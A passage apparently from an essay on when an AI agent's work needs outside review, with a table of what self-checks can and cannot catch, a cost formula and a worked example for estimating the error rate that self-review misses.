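| Is it good? | Length, format, required content | Taste, usefulness, the value of a research idea |
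| Is a surprising result real? | Whether it survives a change in the set-up | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
| Is an action allowed? | Explicit limits, such as a spending cap | Exceptions, unclear instructions, conflicts between rules |
| Should a lesson be kept? | Whether it fits the full record of past observations | Whether the attempt behind it succeeded, if the record does not show this |
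| Should a change to the agent itself be kept? | Whether the new version runs | Tests of ability and safety that the agent did not write |

For the login page, the agent can test what happens when the password is missing once it has identified that case, but it needs someone else's tests or review to cover the cases it missed.

The cost of a mistake determines how often to ask. Outside review prevents eb(1 − s) errors per output, if it catches a share 1 − s of those that self-review misses. If one outside review costs C, and false alarms are cheap to resolve, the review pays for itself when the loss L from an undetected error satisfies

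L > C/(eb(1 − s))

With e at 20 per cent, b at 40 per cent and s at 40 per cent, outside review prevents 4.8 errors per 100 outputs. If each review costs $5, it is worth paying for when an undetected error costs more than about $104. Errors in internal notes may not cost that much, but errors in sending payments or deleting customer data easily could. If an action cannot be undone, the review also has to happen before the agent acts.

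An agent cannot work out b on its own, because its records don't show the errors it misses. A modest number of outside checks is enough to estimate the floor roughly. If experts check 200 randomly chosen outputs that the agent has approved and find 16 wrong, the estimated error rate among approved work is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 13. The estimate applies to that model on that kind of task, so it has to be repeated when either changes or when the agent has updated its own memory, weights or code.
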